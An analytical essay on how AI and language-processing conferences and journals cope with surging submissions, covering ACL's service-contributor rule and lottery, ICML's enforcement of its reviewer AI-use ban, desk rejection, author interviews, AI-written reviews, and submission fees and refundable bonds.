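The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs a shared reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Authors send their papers to one of its regular cycles, then take the finished reviews to a conference. ARR's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* describes how the service ran short of reviewers. Submissions had risen by 62% since the January cycle, from 10,518 to 17,087. The number of qualified reviewers rose by only 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636, and the number of area chairs barely changed, from 1,415 to 1,424.

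The organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave more reviewing work to authors who had submitted several papers. They conceded that this could make reviews worse. Many authors were angry because they had asked for a low load on a form that turned out to apply only to volunteers. ACL Rolling Review refused to reduce anyone's compulsory load, saying nobody else would do the work, but it let authors avoid reviewing by withdrawing their papers without the usual penalty.

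ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), published that September, reverses the order of decisions. Instead of accepting every paper and then looking for enough reviewers, the service works out its capacity and reviews no more than that. From the October 2026 cycle, a submission goes through these steps:

1. The authors name a qualified "service contributor", who will work as a reviewer or chair. It can be one of the authors or somebody else.
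2. The contributor registers within 48 hours of the submission deadline, and vouches that the paper is ready for consideration at a leading conference.
3. The service guarantees review to at most two papers per contributor. If more than two papers name the same person, it chooses among them at random and moves the rest to a lottery.
4. Papers without a contributor also enter the lottery, which allocates whatever capacity is left. The organisers desk-reject the losers.

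No author may submit more than 20 papers in a cycle, or more than five as first or joint first author. Resubmitted papers also need a contributor, because assessing them takes as many people as assessing new ones.

Contributors who have an emergency must find a qualified replacement. If they don't, the organisers desk-reject the papers they serve for and any they co-wrote. The organisers do the same when they judge a contributor "highly irresponsible", and may also bar that contributor from service for a time. A barred contributor's later papers need another contributor or must go through the lottery, so removal from the pool is a real penalty here. Contributors must still do the promised reviews even if the organisers reject the supported paper early, for example for bad formatting.

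The policy is hard on newcomers. ACL has broadened its qualifications, and plans to match new researchers with mentors and certify experienced assistants as full reviewers. But it refused to exempt one submission per newcomer from the service requirement, as ICLR's limit for 2027 in effect does. In the May cycle, 38% of submissions came with no service, and most of their authors had sent only one paper, so exempting one each would have let most of these papers through.

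Authors can ask people outside their team to do the required reviewing, which invites the same trade in favours as gift authorship. But the favour can take much more work at ACL than at ICLR. Someone who sponsors the maximum of 20 papers at ICLR may owe only 0.3 reviews per paper, while an ACL contributor can support only two papers and may have to write ten reviews, or five per paper. Even someone who contributes in return for a favour adds reviewing time, as long as the reviews are genuine. Inventing a false identity is also less useful, since it needs a publication record and someone still has to write the reviews. The requirement stops working if a language model can write an acceptable-looking review as easily as it can write the paper.

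### How many papers the pool can carry

The policy's figures allow a rough estimate of how many unsupported papers would get a review. If 38% of 17,000 submissions come without service, 6,460 papers are unsupported and 10,540 are supported. If every contributor supports two papers, there are 5,270 contributors, who can write 52,700 reviews at the maximum of ten each.

The number of papers they can cover depends on how many reviews each paper needs. ACL Rolling Review's statistics page tracks how many papers have three or more reviews, so three is a reasonable assumption. At that rate all 17,000 papers need 51,000 reviews, which is just within the maximum. But few of the alternatives are so comfortable:

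| Reviews written by each contributor | Reviews per paper | Papers the pool can cover | Unsupported papers that get a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 17,567 | All 6,460 |
| 8 | 3 | 14,053 | 3,513 (54%) |
| 6 | 3 | 10,540 | None |
| 10 | 4 | 13,175 | 2,635 (41%) |
| 8 | 4 | 10,540 | None |

A supported paper brings in up to five reviews and uses three, so three supported papers leave up to six spare reviews, enough for two unsupported papers. The system can therefore handle an unsupported share of up to 40%, only slightly above the 38% of May 2026, and only if everyone does the maximum number of reviews.

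Those figures also leave out area chairs. Each paper needs a meta-review, an area chair's summary and recommendation. A contributor who chairs handles up to 16 papers instead of writing reviews. If the same 5,270 people must supply both reviews and meta-reviews, they can cover about 14,500 papers at three reviews per paper. Roughly 4,000 unsupported papers, or 62% of them, would then get a place.

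Volunteers would raise all these numbers. The May cycle had 10,636 reviewers, twice the number of contributors in the example, and each needed to write only 4.8 reviews for every paper to get three. But the new policy requires only one contributor per supported paper, and the same person may serve for two papers. If qualified co-authors who aren't named as contributors choose not to review, the pool could shrink even as the admission rule becomes stricter.

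The first deadline under the policy was 12 October 2026. In late November the latest item on ACL Rolling Review's news page was still the September announcement, and the page had no figures on how many papers entered the lottery or won a place. Authors have until 23 December to commit reviewed papers to NAACL, ACL's conference for the Americas, according to ACL's *Call for Main Conference Papers* (2026).

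### Why the lottery needs a limit per author

A lottery protects reviewers completely from extra entries, because nobody reads the losing papers, but it doesn't protect the other entrants. Suppose there are 100 spare places and 200 authors who each enter one paper, so everyone has a 50% chance. One of them then uses a language model to write 200 more. With 400 entries for the same 100 places, each paper's chance falls to 25%. The prolific author can expect about 50 places, leaving about 50 for the other 199 authors.

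A cap limits the damage. If the same author may enter at most 20 papers, there are 219 entries, everyone else has a 46% chance of a place, and the author can expect about nine places. With a cap of five, everyone else has a 49% chance. ACL allows an author 20 papers, but only five as first author. The 46% case could therefore arise if collaborators were first authors on the other 15, while somebody working alone could enter only five.

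Even with the cap, each author gains by sending more papers. If all 200 authors enter 20 papers instead of one, each paper's chance falls to 2.5% and each author can still expect half a place, so the 3,800 extra papers gain them nothing. Drawing authors at random and reviewing one paper from each would remove this incentive, but papers with several authors would complicate the draw, and false identities would defeat it. ACL requires every author to have a complete OpenReview profile and an ORCID, a standard identifier for researchers, which makes false identities harder to create.

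A careless paper has the same chance in the lottery as a careful one. Some sorting happens earlier, because an author with three papers and one contributor has reason to support the best two and leave the weakest to chance. But a newcomer with one excellent paper and no contacts has to rely on the lottery.

### What compulsion does to the reviews

A duty to review makes somebody responsible for a review, but it doesn't guarantee that they read the paper. ICML had a public test of this in 2026, after letting reviewers choose between two sets of rules on AI. One banned any use of language models in reviewing, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the text of a review. One stated aim of ICML's *LLM Policy* is to respect authors who don't want their papers fed to a model.

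*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers who had accepted the ban broke it in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their designated reviewers had broken the ban. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were designated on these papers, and the other 108 were not designated on any paper still under consideration. The organisers deleted the offending reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews broke the rule.

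The organisers used a technique that catches people who give a paper to a chatbot and paste its answer into the review. A person then checked every flagged case. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They acknowledge that the technique was easy to evade and publicly known for almost the whole reviewing period, so it probably caught only the most careless offenders.

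ICML has not published the figures needed to tell whether compelled reviewers cheat more than others. Of the offenders, 79% were fulfilling a duty attached to a paper, but ICML has not said what share of all reviewers under the ban had the same duty. If that share was also 79%, compelled reviewers were no more likely to break the ban than the rest. The organisers also make no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews, so the case is evidence about broken promises more than about review quality.

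Enforcement also used up reviewing capacity. ICML lost the 795 reviews it deleted, and more from the 51 people it removed. Area chairs had to look for replacements late in the process, and the organisers warned that authors whose papers had just been rejected might stop responding. Rejecting 497 papers freed their reviewers from further work, but some of those papers already had a full set of reviews, and the time spent on those reviews could not be recovered.

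Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, called the exercise a farce in argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. He objected that ICML had based its rules partly on a survey that 74 of 500 reviewers answered. His more fundamental objection was that peer review at these conferences had already lost its meaning, and that making it more burdensome pushes people to hand the work to AI. He expected reviewers to evade the detection the following year.

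When NeurIPS adopted a similar technique, other critics worried about its effect on trust. The Scientist (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover: "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects." Auer had at first rejected a paper because he mistook the organisers' marking for the authors' own. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, said that people blame reviewers too much because reviewers are "the visible point of failure".

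ICML's organisers reply that they were only enforcing an agreement. Everyone under the ban on using AI had chosen it or said they would accept either rule. Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, told The Scientist that researchers had shown "overwhelming support", because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI text without any effort.

The consent argument is a good answer to the complaint that the penalty was unfair to the reviewers, but a weaker one where their co-authors are concerned. It doesn't address Recht's point about incentives. Suppose a reviewer can save 24 hours by having a model write six reviews, and faces a 10% chance of losing a paper. If the paper took 300 hours to write, the expected loss is 30 hours, so the threat works. If a model wrote it in three hours, the expected loss is 18 minutes, so the threat is weakest for the people who can replace a paper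 most easily.

### Reviewers who compete with the authors they judge

Reciprocal reviewing also has authors review their rivals' papers. *Peer Review and Competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants made pictures on a computer, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed one another's work. Participants whose pictures were accepted by the same exhibition had to share a reward in some sessions, while each accepted picture earned a separate reward in others.

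Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative, but it also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. Competing reviewers also rejected more pictures. To find out whether this raised standards, Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 ratings from people online who had no stake in the result. The accepted pictures were no better on average than those accepted without competition, because competing reviewers had rejected more of the good ones too.

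How much a contestant gains from a rival's defeat depends heavily on the number of contestants. With two, as in AI debate, each side gains whatever the other loses. At ICLR 2026, which accepted 5,355 of 19,525 submissions, a reviewer who unfairly got one good paper rejected would have freed at most one place, with some 14,000 other papers competing for it, so self-interest alone gives reviewers little reason to do this. But conferences match papers to reviewers by expertise, so a reviewer may well be assigned the one paper that would beat their own to a result, and would then gain much more from getting it rejected.

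Authors who review each other can also trade favours. During the discussion period at ICLR 2026, someone exploited a weakness in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many papers. ICLR immediately began receiving reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment, and of reviewers who felt pressured to change their scores. Many of the cases came from people outside the ICLR community. The organisers froze the discussion, restored every score to its value before the authors' responses and gave each paper a new area chair. The area chairs had extra work as a result and were given much longer to make their final assessments.

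## Rejecting submissions before full review

A venue can also protect its reviewers by screening submissions quickly and sending only those that pass to full review. Reiter (2026), in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, reports that *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL), a language-processing journal, desk-rejects two-thirds of its submissions in some months. Reiter, one of its editors-in-chief, used to doubt the practice, partly because editors had unfairly desk-rejected his own papers, but the rising number of submissions changed his mind.

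### What a screen saves and loses

Call a paper good if full review would accept it, and poor otherwise. The screen's catch rate is the share of poor papers it rejects, and its false-rejection rate is the share of good papers it rejects. Then:

**hours saved = (poor papers × catch rate + good papers × false-rejection rate) × review hours per paper − all papers × screening hours per paper**

**good papers lost = good papers × false-rejection rate**

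Suppose a venue receives 1,000 papers, of which 300 are good, and a full review takes 12 hours. Suppose also that screening takes 15 minutes per paper, the upper end of the 10 to 15 minutes that Reiter says an editor spends looking at one. If screening catches half of the poor papers and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, it turns away 350 poor papers and 15 good ones. That avoids 4,380 hours of reviewing and takes 250 hours, for a net saving of 4,130 hours.

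A harsher editor might reject 80% of the poor papers and 20% of the good ones. The saving rises to 7,190 hours, but the venue loses 60 good papers. The first screen saved 275 hours for each good paper lost, while the harsher one saves only 68 more hours for each additional good paper lost.

A 15-minute look at every paper also has to reject at least 2% of them to save as much time as it takes, because 15 minutes is about 2% of the 12 hours a full review takes.

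If the editor lets a poor paper through, reviewers can still reject it, though this takes 12 hours of reviewing. They can't correct the rejection of a good paper, because they never see it. Its authors will probably send it to another venue, which then has to review it, so the field saves less time than the formula gives.

False rejections are also hard to count, because nobody reviews the rejected papers. Appeals are a poor guide to their number. An account in Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, describes in-house rejections at the publisher APS as somewhat arbitrary, yet few authors challenge them. A venue could estimate false rejections directly by sending reviewers a random sample of the papers it plans to reject, without telling them about the planned rejections. Reviewing 100 such papers would take 1,200 hours.

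### Papers that break the rules

Formatting violations are the most common and least controversial reason for desk rejection at TACL. Reiter mentions a 40-page Word document that had nothing to do with language processing, and assumes that its author had an AI agent send it to many journals. Editors can check for such problems very quickly and seldom reject a good paper by doing so, except when they enforce a page limit on one that is slightly too long.

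ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers in 2026, about 4% of its valid submissions, for breaking procedural or content rules. Paper Copilot, which counts differently, puts the share at 4.6%, up from 1.3% in 2025 and 0.7% in 2024. ICLR attributes part of the rise to invented references, which language models sometimes produce.

To find them, ICLR used a program that extracted each paper's references and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The program had a "significant" false-positive rate, which ICLR does not quantify. For example, it would flag a reference to a real paper if the authors had translated the title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged submission, and authors could appeal.

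A hypothetical example shows why so much human checking was necessary. Suppose 200 of 20,000 papers contain invented references, and a program flags 95% of those papers and 5% of the rest. It flags 190 papers with invented references and 990 without, so if every flagged paper were rejected, more than four in five rejections would be wrong. If three people each spend 15 minutes on every flagged paper, the check takes 885 hours, and rejecting the 190 papers with invented references avoids 2,280 hours of reviewing.

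That saving depends on finding the papers before reviewers read them. ICLR announced its response to AI-generated papers after reviews were public and the discussion period had begun. Rejecting a paper at that stage punishes its authors and may deter others the following year, but reviewers have already spent their time on it.

Even a perfect reference check would remove few papers in some fields. A research letter in *The Lancet* examined almost 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026). About one in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise but still under 0.4% of papers. These papers had already got into a public archive, so the share among submissions may be higher.

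The check may not stay useful for long. A November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that invented references "may be a thing of the past". Better models, or a reference checker that authors run themselves, would eliminate such references without improving the research.

Some authors leave plainer evidence. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten arXiv papers that describe some of their results as placeholders or leave blanks where results should be. One states that "all values are simulated placeholder results". Nihar Shah, who also helped run ICML's reviewing in 2026, found the papers with an automated search and checked them by hand. He cautions that such statements do not prove that the authors used AI or meant to deceive. An author can also evade this search by deleting one sentence.

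Programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text are even less reliable. ICLR used them only to decide which papers area chairs should examine, and rejected a paper only if someone found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Reiter likewise considers it bad practice to reject a paper solely because such a program flagged it.

### Predicting what reviewers will decide

An editor can also reject a paper that follows the rules but seems very unlikely to be accepted. Reiter calls this the most controversial kind of desk rejection. At TACL a second editor checks each such decision, but Reiter worries that unusual papers, including interdisciplinary ones, are more likely than incremental papers to be rejected after a quick look, and may be more useful. If he is right, the average false-rejection rate understates the damage, because the wrongly rejected papers tend to be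 the more useful ones.

NeurIPS rejected some papers before full review in 2020. Area chairs read papers lightly and picked those they expected to fail, and senior area chairs cross-checked the choices. Synced's *Poorly-Explained NeurIPS 2020 Desk-Rejects Peeve ML Researchers* (2020) quotes a complaint on Reddit that it was "a super noisy process". One complaint doesn't establish an error rate, but a senior area chair who also reads lightly may well make the same mistake as the area chair.

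Checking authors' records takes even less work, and ICLR's figures allow a rough test of how well those records predict acceptance. In 2026, papers with no author among the conference's reviewers and organisers were accepted less often than the rest, but the figures imply that ICLR still accepted roughly 450 of about 3,900. Rejecting the whole group unread would therefore have removed about 24% of the papers that ICLR did not accept, along with 8% of those it did.

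The estimate is rough, partly because ICLR's rounded shares imply almost 1,000 desk rejections in this group alone, more than the 779 it reports overall. Still, 450 good papers is a lot to lose, and all of them would have come from outsiders and newcomers.

AAAI, a large general AI conference, screens papers more slowly and carefully. It reviews them in two phases, and only papers that do well enough in the first go on to the second. Suppose a full review consists of three four-hour reviews, two of them in the first phase, and half of 1,000 papers fail that phase. The conference saves 500 reviews, or 2,000 hours out of 12,000. It could save at most a third of the hours, since every paper gets the first two reviews. But two people have read each rejected paper properly, so the false-rejection rate should be much lower than after a 15-minute look.

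### When poor papers look good

A quick look works because some visible features of a paper tend to go with careful research. Someone who formats the references correctly, writes clearly and describes the experiments in a sensible order has usually been careful with the experiments too. Language models can give any paper these features, so an editor can infer less from them than before.

Consider the same 1,000 papers after AI tools have improved the appearance of the 700 poor ones. The first row below is the original screen. The others show what might happen if the catch rate then fell to 20%, and what the venue might do to bring it back to 50%:

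| Screen | Time per paper | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Hours saved | Good papers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 15 minutes | 50% | 5% | 4,130 | 15 |
| Same screen afterwards | 15 minutes | 20% | 5% | 1,610 | 15 |
| Harsher screen | 15 minutes | 50% | 20% | 4,670 | 60 |
| Longer look | 1 hour | 50% | 5% | 3,380 | 15 |

The venue can save less reviewing time, reject more good papers or spend longer on each submission. If it does nothing, more poor papers reach tired reviewers, who make more mistakes. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post on a statistics blog, calls this a "review death spiral", in which noisier reviewing encourages people to submit sloppy papers because they might get lucky.

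Many AI-written papers are still unclear. Reiter finds that their sentences are fine but the paragraphs don't add up to a coherent account. TACL desk-rejects a paper if an editor can't understand it after 10 to 15 minutes, and TMLR put more weight on clear writing in its acceptance criteria in August 2026. Screening for clarity is useful whoever wrote the paper, because unclear papers are hard to review. But it will stop catching AI-written papers if models learn to write clearly, and it could also penalise researchers who have good results but write badly.

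Tools meant to help honest authors can also make screening harder. Before the 2026 deadline, STOC offered authors feedback from a Gemini-based tool, which STOC's *Experimental Program* describes as a way to find technical mistakes and improve papers. Correcting mistakes is a real gain, but an author who can run the same checks as the editor can keep revising until the paper passes, whether or not the research has improved.

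### Asking authors about their papers

Editors can screen a submission by questioning its authors instead of examining the text. In September 2026, TMLR described a small trial in which Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, took ten submissions headed for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work.

The trial suggests that editors picked the right papers, but it provides little evidence of how accurate the questioning was, because all ten papers were already under suspicion. There was no comparison group of authors with good papers, some of whom might also have struggled.

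*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison in an experiment with 31 researchers. Shah is also one of its four authors. For each participant, a language model generated eight questions about a paper they had written and eight about an unfamiliar one. Participants had 15 minutes for each set. For some questions, they had to tell a true claim from altered versions of it. Others were about why the authors had made a choice that the paper doesn't explain, what a background concept meant, or when the main finding would no longer hold.

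The automated scores separated the two kinds of paper with an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen score on a participant's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one 90% of the time. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a pass mark that fails 5% of real authors would fail about 57% of non-authors, and one that fails 10% of real authors would fail about 70% of non-authors.

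Participants did not score significantly better on unfamiliar papers from their own field than on papers from outside it. This is encouraging because it suggests that general expertise is a weak substitute for knowing the paper, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Participants thought deep questions about minor details tested understanding better than questions about a paper's overall importance, which anyone can answer from the introduction.

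Questioning authors may keep working after other screens weaken because AI has reduced the time needed to write a paper much more than the time needed to understand one. In the earlier example, a paper that took three hours to write still took 12 to review. If the author needs another 20 hours to learn the paper well enough to pass an interview, the paper again takes its author longer than its reviewers. The interview restores some of the limit that effort used to place on submissions, and the author learns something.

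The test works only if authors answer for themselves. Payan and colleagues tested people in person, under supervision, but an author at home could pass the questions to a language model. Their participants also had no reason to study the unfamiliar paper in advance, whereas someone who has submitted a generated paper would. In practice, the test may therefore catch a smaller share of such people than the experiment suggests.

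Payan and colleagues add that a contributor may fail questions about parts of the project they didn't work on, so they oppose treating a poor score as proof of a violation. Someone who understands a paper perfectly can still have fabricated its data.

TMLR will nevertheless use the system from January 2027. According to TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), some authors will have to take an automated interview before their papers can go to full review. The interviews are automated because of the volume of submissions. Jessica reports that TMLR went from receiving 500 submissions about every 60 days to 500 every 19 days, or about 26 a day. If editors spent half an hour on each, it would take them 13 hours a day.

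STOC 2027 requires authors to explain their paper in a video, a rule that is easier to administer. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that the organisers still judge the paper, don't need the video to be polished and won't publish it. Reviewers may watch it to understand the result, particularly if they suspect that AI wrote the paper and that the authors couldn't present it properly at the conference.

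Every author has to make a video, but reviewers spend no time on it unless they choose to watch it. Nobody can interrupt a recording with a question, so an author can read out a script that a model wrote and may need to understand very little of it. The requirement should screen out people who won't appear on camera or who stumble over their own terms, but not anyone willing to rehearse.

One can also fairly object to rejecting a correct and important paper because its authors can't explain it. STOC answers that a conference is a place to meet as well as a way to select papers, and that a talk is of little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions. TMLR answers that such authors take credit for work they can't take responsibility for. Neither answer would satisfy a judge who only wants to know whether a claim is true, because the author's ignorance is at most a reason to check the claim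 more carefully.

### Adding machine reviewers

A venue can raise its reviewing capacity, instead of turning papers away, by having AI systems do some of the reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes the first large deployment, at AAAI's 2026 conference, where each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred them to human reviews on technical accuracy and on suggestions for research. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show how many of the errors reported in the AI reviews were real.

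In July 2026 TMLR began an experiment that adds one AI review to the usual human reviews of each submission. The AI review covers only soundness, meaning whether the evidence supports the claims, and leaves other judgments to people. Stanford computer scientist James Zou recommends a similar division of labour in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), saying that AI is good at spotting gaps but judgment calls still need humans. If checking soundness takes half of a 12-hour review, a machine that could do all of it would halve the reviewer's work. TMLR's arrangement saves less time because human reviewers still read every paper and may have to investigate the machine's false alarms.

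Gary King and Steven Worthington, of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, make a stronger claim for AI reviews. Inside Higher Ed reports that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, which pays academics to comment on drafts before submission. They then had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a review to pair with each human one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the pairs and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors judged ten random pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

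Some features of the study make the result more credible. The human reviewers were paid and had incentives to do well, so they probably set a higher standard than the average unpaid reviewer. King also says he and Worthington expected to find a justification for human reviewing, and the result threatens the service they studied.

But the near-unanimous verdict comes mostly from one AI model judging another's work, and language models may tend to rate the same kinds of review highly. The human check covered only ten papers. If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% corresponds to 26 of 30 judgments. Ratings of review quality also don't establish whether the criticisms were correct or whether the reviews would lead a journal to accept the right papers. A confident, well-organised review could score highly and still miss a fatal error. The study had not been peer reviewed.

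King and Worthington themselves warn that AI reviews could push research towards conventional ideas, and King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science". Several reviews from the same model may also miss the same errors. If three independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing an error, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. Three copies of a model with the same blind spot could all miss it half the time. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a May 2026 paper that the newsletter Scalene summarises, argues that AI reviewers do not meet the conditions for diverse reviewing.

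King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop using human reviewers routinely. Authors would submit a paper along with an AI review, generated with the journal's official prompt, and their reply to that review. An editor would then decide on the paper, ordering a human review only if necessary. Because authors could run the official prompt as often as they liked, they could keep revising a paper until the AI review contained no objections. The editor might therefore generate a second AI review with a private prompt. Authors would find it harder to tailor a paper to a prompt they couldn't see, but if they knew which model the editor used, they could still look for errors that it tends to miss.

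## Submission fees and refundable bonds

Editors have to spend time on every paper they screen. A fee leaves some of the screening to authors, who often know better than an editor whether a paper is any good. It can also make up for some of the effort that writing a paper used to take. But a fee charges good and bad papers alike, which a refundable bond is meant to avoid.

### When submitting is worthwhile

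A self-interested author submits a paper if:

**chance of acceptance × value of acceptance > effort + fee**

Dividing by the value of acceptance gives the lowest chance at which submitting is worthwhile:

**minimum chance = (effort + fee) ÷ value of acceptance**

Suppose acceptance is worth $20,000 to an author, mostly in career prospects, and the author values an hour of work at $20. A paper that takes 300 hours then costs $6,000 in time, so it is worth writing only if it has at least a 30% chance of acceptance. If a language model cuts the work to three hours, the time costs $60 and a 0.3% chance is enough.

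| Fee | Minimum chance for a three-hour paper | Minimum chance for a 300-hour paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 30% |
| $100 | 0.8% | 30.5% |
| $1,000 | 5.3% | 35% |
| $5,940 | 30% | 59.7% |

A fee of $5,940 would restore the old threshold for generated papers, but it would also double the threshold for people who still take 300 hours. A fee of $100 hardly affects the careful author, but it stops only generated papers with almost no chance of acceptance. At that fee, someone who generates 100 papers, each with a 2% chance, would spend $16,000 on effort and fees and could expect two acceptances worth $40,000 in total. The fee would have to exceed $340 per paper to make this unprofitable.

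Small fees have more effect on authors who gain less from acceptance. If acceptance is worth $2,000, a $100 fee raises the minimum chance of acceptance that makes a three-hour paper worth writing and submitting from 3% to 8%. Some of the authors this deters are padding a CV, but others are amateurs or people working outside universities, who may have good papers but little to gain professionally from publishing them.

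A fee also differs from effort in its timing, because authors do the work before they know how a paper will turn out and decide whether to pay the fee afterwards. Someone who has spent 300 hours on a disappointing paper would lose almost nothing more by submitting it for free, so a fee gives them a reason not to submit it.

### IJCAI's 100-dollar fee

IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set a $100 fee for each submission to the 2026 conference but waived it if none of the paper's authors appeared on another submission.

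For someone who writes alone, a second paper therefore costs $200, because the first loses its waiver too. Each further paper adds $100, up to $800 for eight papers, the most IJCAI allowed one author to submit. As with a cap, a professor's other submissions can affect a student's only paper, but a $100 bill is much milder than losing the paper.

False identities don't help anyone avoid a flat fee per paper, because ten papers cost the same under one name as under ten. IJCAI's waiver loses this advantage, since someone who generates ten papers and finds ten friends to each pose as the sole author of one pays nothing. However, authors could not avoid the fee by dropping a colleague who had other submissions at the last minute, because IJCAI fixed the author lists a week before payment was due.

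IJCAI promised to spend all the proceeds on its reviewers, and to reward those who met its standards for punctual reviews and took part in discussions. An IJCAI registration page mentions "PPI benefits" alongside the members' discount, so some reviewers may have received the money as cheaper registration. The $100 fee doesn't buy much reviewing, since every paper received at least two reviews and, if each took four hours, the fee comes to at most $12.50 an hour.

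The organisers also promised to assess the initiative, but they don't appear to have published an assessment, so its effect on the number of submissions is unknown. Submission totals alone would not show this effect, because the conference also capped submissions and expected authors to be available to review.

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) describes a 2003 experimental study of email postage in which charging made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages. Variable charges for use had more effect than a flat charge for access. However, recipients did not treat postage as a sign that a message was valuable. If reviewers reacted the same way, a fee could reduce the number of papers without making reviewers more likely to trust those still submitted.

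Economics journals have long charged submission fees. Journals in any field can also deter weak submissions by replying slowly, because authors lose time if they cannot submit the paper elsewhere while they wait. A fee is less wasteful because it can pay a reviewer, while the author's lost time benefits nobody. Slow replies are also especially hard on researchers whose contracts are about to end.

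### Who can afford to pay

The decision formula gives a dollar the same value for everyone. But a $100 fee is an hour's pay for someone who earns $100 an hour and more than a week's pay for someone who earns $2 an hour. A rich laboratory may therefore submit a paper with a 2% chance while a poor researcher holds back one with a 50% chance. The fee selects partly for wealth, and reviewers miss papers they would want to see.

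Van Alstyne raised a similar concern about plans by Yahoo and AOL to charge bulk emailers for direct access to inboxes. He predicted in BU Today's *how to kill spam dead in its tracks* that the charge would reduce fraudulent messages but increase unsolicited advertising, because companies with enough money could buy the appearance of legitimacy.

A venue can waive the fee for people who can't afford it, but it then has to check their finances or trust what they say. IJCAI's waiver needs no such checks because it ignores income, which means it covers a rich author who submits one paper but not a poor author who submits two.

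The fee could also rise with each paper an author submits. If the first were free, the second cost $100, the third $200, and so on, an author with two papers would pay $100 instead of the $200 IJCAI would charge, and an author with eight would pay $2,800 instead of $800. Most of the burden would fall on prolific authors, who are more likely to have funding. But like any discount based on the number of papers per person, this would bring back the weaknesses of a cap, since someone could submit eight papers under eight false identities and pay nothing.

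Payment in reviewing work, as at ACL, depends less on wealth, although it excludes people who aren't qualified to review.

### Deposits that honest authors get back

Everyone puts down the same bond, but authors of bad papers are more likely to lose it, so they pay more on average. The expected charge is:

**expected charge = bond × chance of losing it**

An honest author with a sound paper loses the bond only if the judge makes a mistake, so the expected charge is the bond multiplied by the judge's error rate on sound papers. An author with a false paper pays the bond multiplied by the share of false papers that the judge catches. With a bond of $500, the charges would be:

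| Judge | Sound papers judged false | False papers caught | Expected charge for a sound paper | Expected charge for a false paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2% | 90% | $10 | $450 |
| Inaccurate | 20% | 60% | $100 | $300 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | $250 | $250 |

A false paper costs its author 45 times as much as a sound one with the accurate judge, but only three times as much with the inaccurate judge. With a judge who guesses, the bond is a $250 fee on every paper. Raising the bond to $750 would bring the charge for a false paper under the inaccurate judge back to $450, but honest authors would then expect to pay $150, 15 times as much as with the accurate judge and the original bond.

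Overloaded judges make more mistakes, so a bond distinguishes least between true and false papers when a venue most needs it to. A bond saves time only by discouraging people from submitting false papers, because somebody must still check a submitted paper to decide whether its author should lose the money. If the venue can check only one paper in ten, the expected charge for a false paper falls from $450 to $45 even with the accurate judge, and the bond must rise to $5,000 to bring it back to $450.

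A higher bond makes the wealth problem worse. An honest author facing the accurate judge loses only $10 on average, but must still put up $500 and accept a small risk of losing all of it. A poor author may be unable to take a risk that a rich one can ignore.

The rule for losing the bond matters as much as the bond's size. If a conference kept the bond for every rejected paper, authors would lose it on about 73% of submissions at ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate, including many that were correct but not exciting enough. The bond would then work much like a fee that is refunded on acceptance. To protect honest authors, a venue has to keep the bond only when a paper is false or frivolous, which is a separate judgment from whether to publish it.

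### Bonds on email from strangers

Loder and colleagues worked out the economics of such deposits for unsolicited email. Senders know what is in their messages, and recipients have to spend time finding out. Under the proposed "attention bond", a first message from a stranger would go through these steps:

1. The recipient announces how much money a stranger must put at risk.
2. The sender attaches a bond of at least that amount. If the bond is missing or too small, the system destroys the message unread.
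3. The recipient reads the message and decides, entirely at her own discretion, whether to keep the bond or return it.
4. If she wants to hear from the sender again, she can put them on a list of people who no longer need a bond.

Suppose the bond is 20 cents, and the recipient keeps it for 5% of messages from old friends and 95% of advertisements. An old friend then pays an average of one cent per message, and an advertiser pays 19 cents, or $190,000 for a million advertisements.

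Loder and colleagues compare the bond with a flat tax on every message. A tax can block useful messages that benefit their senders little, while letting through unwanted ones that are very profitable. People who already know each other also pay the tax, whereas the bond applies only to first contact.

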